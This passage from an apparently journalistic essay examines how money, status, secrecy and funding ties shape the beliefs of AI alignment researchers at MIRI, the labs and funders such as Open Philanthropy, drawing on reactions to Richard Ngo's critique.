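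Another of Ngo's readers offered an explanation that doesn't assume bad reasoning. Capabilities may have been much easier to advance than alignment, especially while models were weak, and anyone who drew attention to the importance of powerful AI would also have inspired some people to race towards it. Researchers with no personal stake might then have ended up with much the same record. This is a serious alternative to Ngo's account of the results, but it does not explain why so few people criticised their employers in public, which fear and loyalty explain more naturally.

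*Pragmatisation the way forward*, a September 2026 reply to Ngo, accepts his diagnosis but not his remedy, which is for individuals to show more integrity and the community to adopt better norms. The reply proposes working with money and power instead. Researchers would keep an intellectual wing with high standards, while others promoted its findings to legislators, insurers and investors, and learned from people who had regulated nuclear power, biotechnology and banks. The reply concedes that companies sometimes capture their regulators, but argues that even a flawed regulator has more influence than a blog post. This approach could change labs' incentives, but it would not help anyone judge how much to trust the regulator's advisers, many of whom would presumably come from the same labs and non-profits.

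### Pressures on the pessimists

MIRI has the opposite interest. A charity that raises money to solve a very hard problem will find fundraising more difficult if its donors decide that the labs are solving it. This incentive probably grew when MIRI turned to advocacy, because its case for halting AI depends on alignment being too hard for the labs to manage.

Status can also draw people toward beliefs that flatter them. In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that a safe project to build human-level AI would need people with a particular way of thinking about alignment, and that in practice this meant trusting him or Soares. If alignment takes a rare kind of mind, the few who have it become extremely important. Lab leaders can hold an equally flattering belief, that the world will be safer if they build powerful AI before someone less careful does.

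MIRI's actions are its best answer to the charge of self-interest. It lost credit by keeping its research secret, a policy Ngo cites as an example of integrity. Yudkowsky and Soares later said publicly that their research had failed, which is a strange thing to do if the aim is to raise money for research. But neither decision required them to say that alignment was easier than they had thought. Admitting that a method has failed is painful, but they could do so and still believe the problem is very hard.

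Individuals mostly have a financial incentive to join the labs, since someone who could do MIRI's mathematics could probably earn more at one of them. Social pressure can push the other way. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, one person said that working at a lab, especially on capabilities research, seriously damages a person's reputation in his immediate circle. Another member of that circle deliberately keeps a social distance from anyone who has joined a lab. A third reader thought this was true of the people around MIRI and LessWrong, but that lab staff had high status in the wider, more professional world of effective altruism.

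Someone in the first circle who begins to find the labs' evidence convincing may therefore lose friends by acting on it. Fear can have a similar effect. Kulveit observed that people who resist money and prestige often do so by letting the thought of doom overrule all their other motives, which he considers unhealthy and bad for original research. These are observations by members of the community, and nobody has tested whether the people they describe would otherwise be more optimistic.

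It is also easier to agree with a small group than to correct it. Krueger has tried to get alignment researchers to publish in ordinary machine-learning venues, but he reports that they told him they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were busy. The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people whom existing members trust, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that hiring someone he knew was far easier than vetting a stranger. These practices save time, but they also mean that newcomers have usually impressed people who already hold the community's views.

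Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and of grant-makers for making it fashionable to study the internal mechanisms of neural networks. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to this work ignore mainstream venues and rediscover existing methods.

Peer review would be only a partial remedy. Reviewers in computer science are unpaid and overworked, and some use ChatGPT to do their reviews. Even careful reviewers, like the academics who assessed MIRI's papers in 2016, can rarely tell whether a result will matter for a superintelligence.

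Marks thinks this should worry people who admire theory. He told Ngo that people who judge research mainly by argument, without useful applications as a test, are vulnerable to intellectual fads. Ngo replied that a field can take decades to recognise a real breakthrough. Both are right, and a researcher who has been ignored for ten years cannot easily tell whether he has followed a fad or made a breakthrough that others have yet to recognise.

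Critics of the labs have incentives too. One reader told Ngo that he was probably more respected now than when he was at OpenAI, and might be following rewards of his own. Ngo had already acknowledged that his money and prestige from OpenAI made it easier for him to recommend sacrifice to others.

### Funders

In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, eight times as much as it gave MIRI that year, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

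Open Philanthropy disclosed these connections, which created an obvious conflict of interest but do not prove that friendship decided the grant. It had already judged MIRI's research to be unpromising, and an observer with no friends at either organisation might have agreed. But the two advisers had chosen to work in the style of research that the grant supported, so their advice was less independent than advice from people with no stake in it.

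Funders still connect much of the field. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient. Coefficient has hired and funded people with close ties to the labs and to the non-profits that test the labs' models. One of its senior advisers on AI, for example, is married to Christiano. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such conflicts in good faith.

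The form of a grant can influence research as much as the funder's opinions do. One of Ngo's readers thought that small grants and short training programmes had pushed junior researchers into copying Redwood's experiments on AI control. They had to start building within days, when they might have done better to spend six weeks learning why Redwood had chosen the problem. Lab shares may soon have a similar influence outside the labs. Another reader asked who would get the money if Anthropic gave away, say, $5 billion next year, and expected it to go to people who already had status or knew how to court donors. A non-profit that hopes for such a gift has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

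### Pulling the camps together and apart

Pay, computing power and the commercial value of well-behaved models have mostly blurred the divide between the camps. They gave people who had absorbed MIRI's worries a reason to work at labs, and labs a reason to hire them. Funders and training programmes did the same for newcomers. The camps' members mixed more than their beliefs did, as Hubinger's career shows.

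Secrecy and reputation have hardened the division between the two camps. Pessimists have good reason to discount reassuring results when a company's lawyers and publicists decide what its researchers can publish. Pessimists who avoid people at the labs also hear fewer of the doubts those people express in private. This makes it easier for each side to believe the other is arguing in bad faith.

Outsiders can allow for these pressures by giving more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. While working at Anthropic, Marks wrote that speeding up a favourite AI company was very unlikely to be anyone's best way of improving the world. He also warned job-seekers that lab employees might mislead them about the value of the work. On the other side, Yudkowsky praised an early OpenAI paper on using RLHF to train models to summarise text, because the researchers had foreseen that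 pushing the method too hard would make it fail and measured when it did. After a reader reminded him of this in 2026, Ngo said it moved him somewhat towards thinking RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time.
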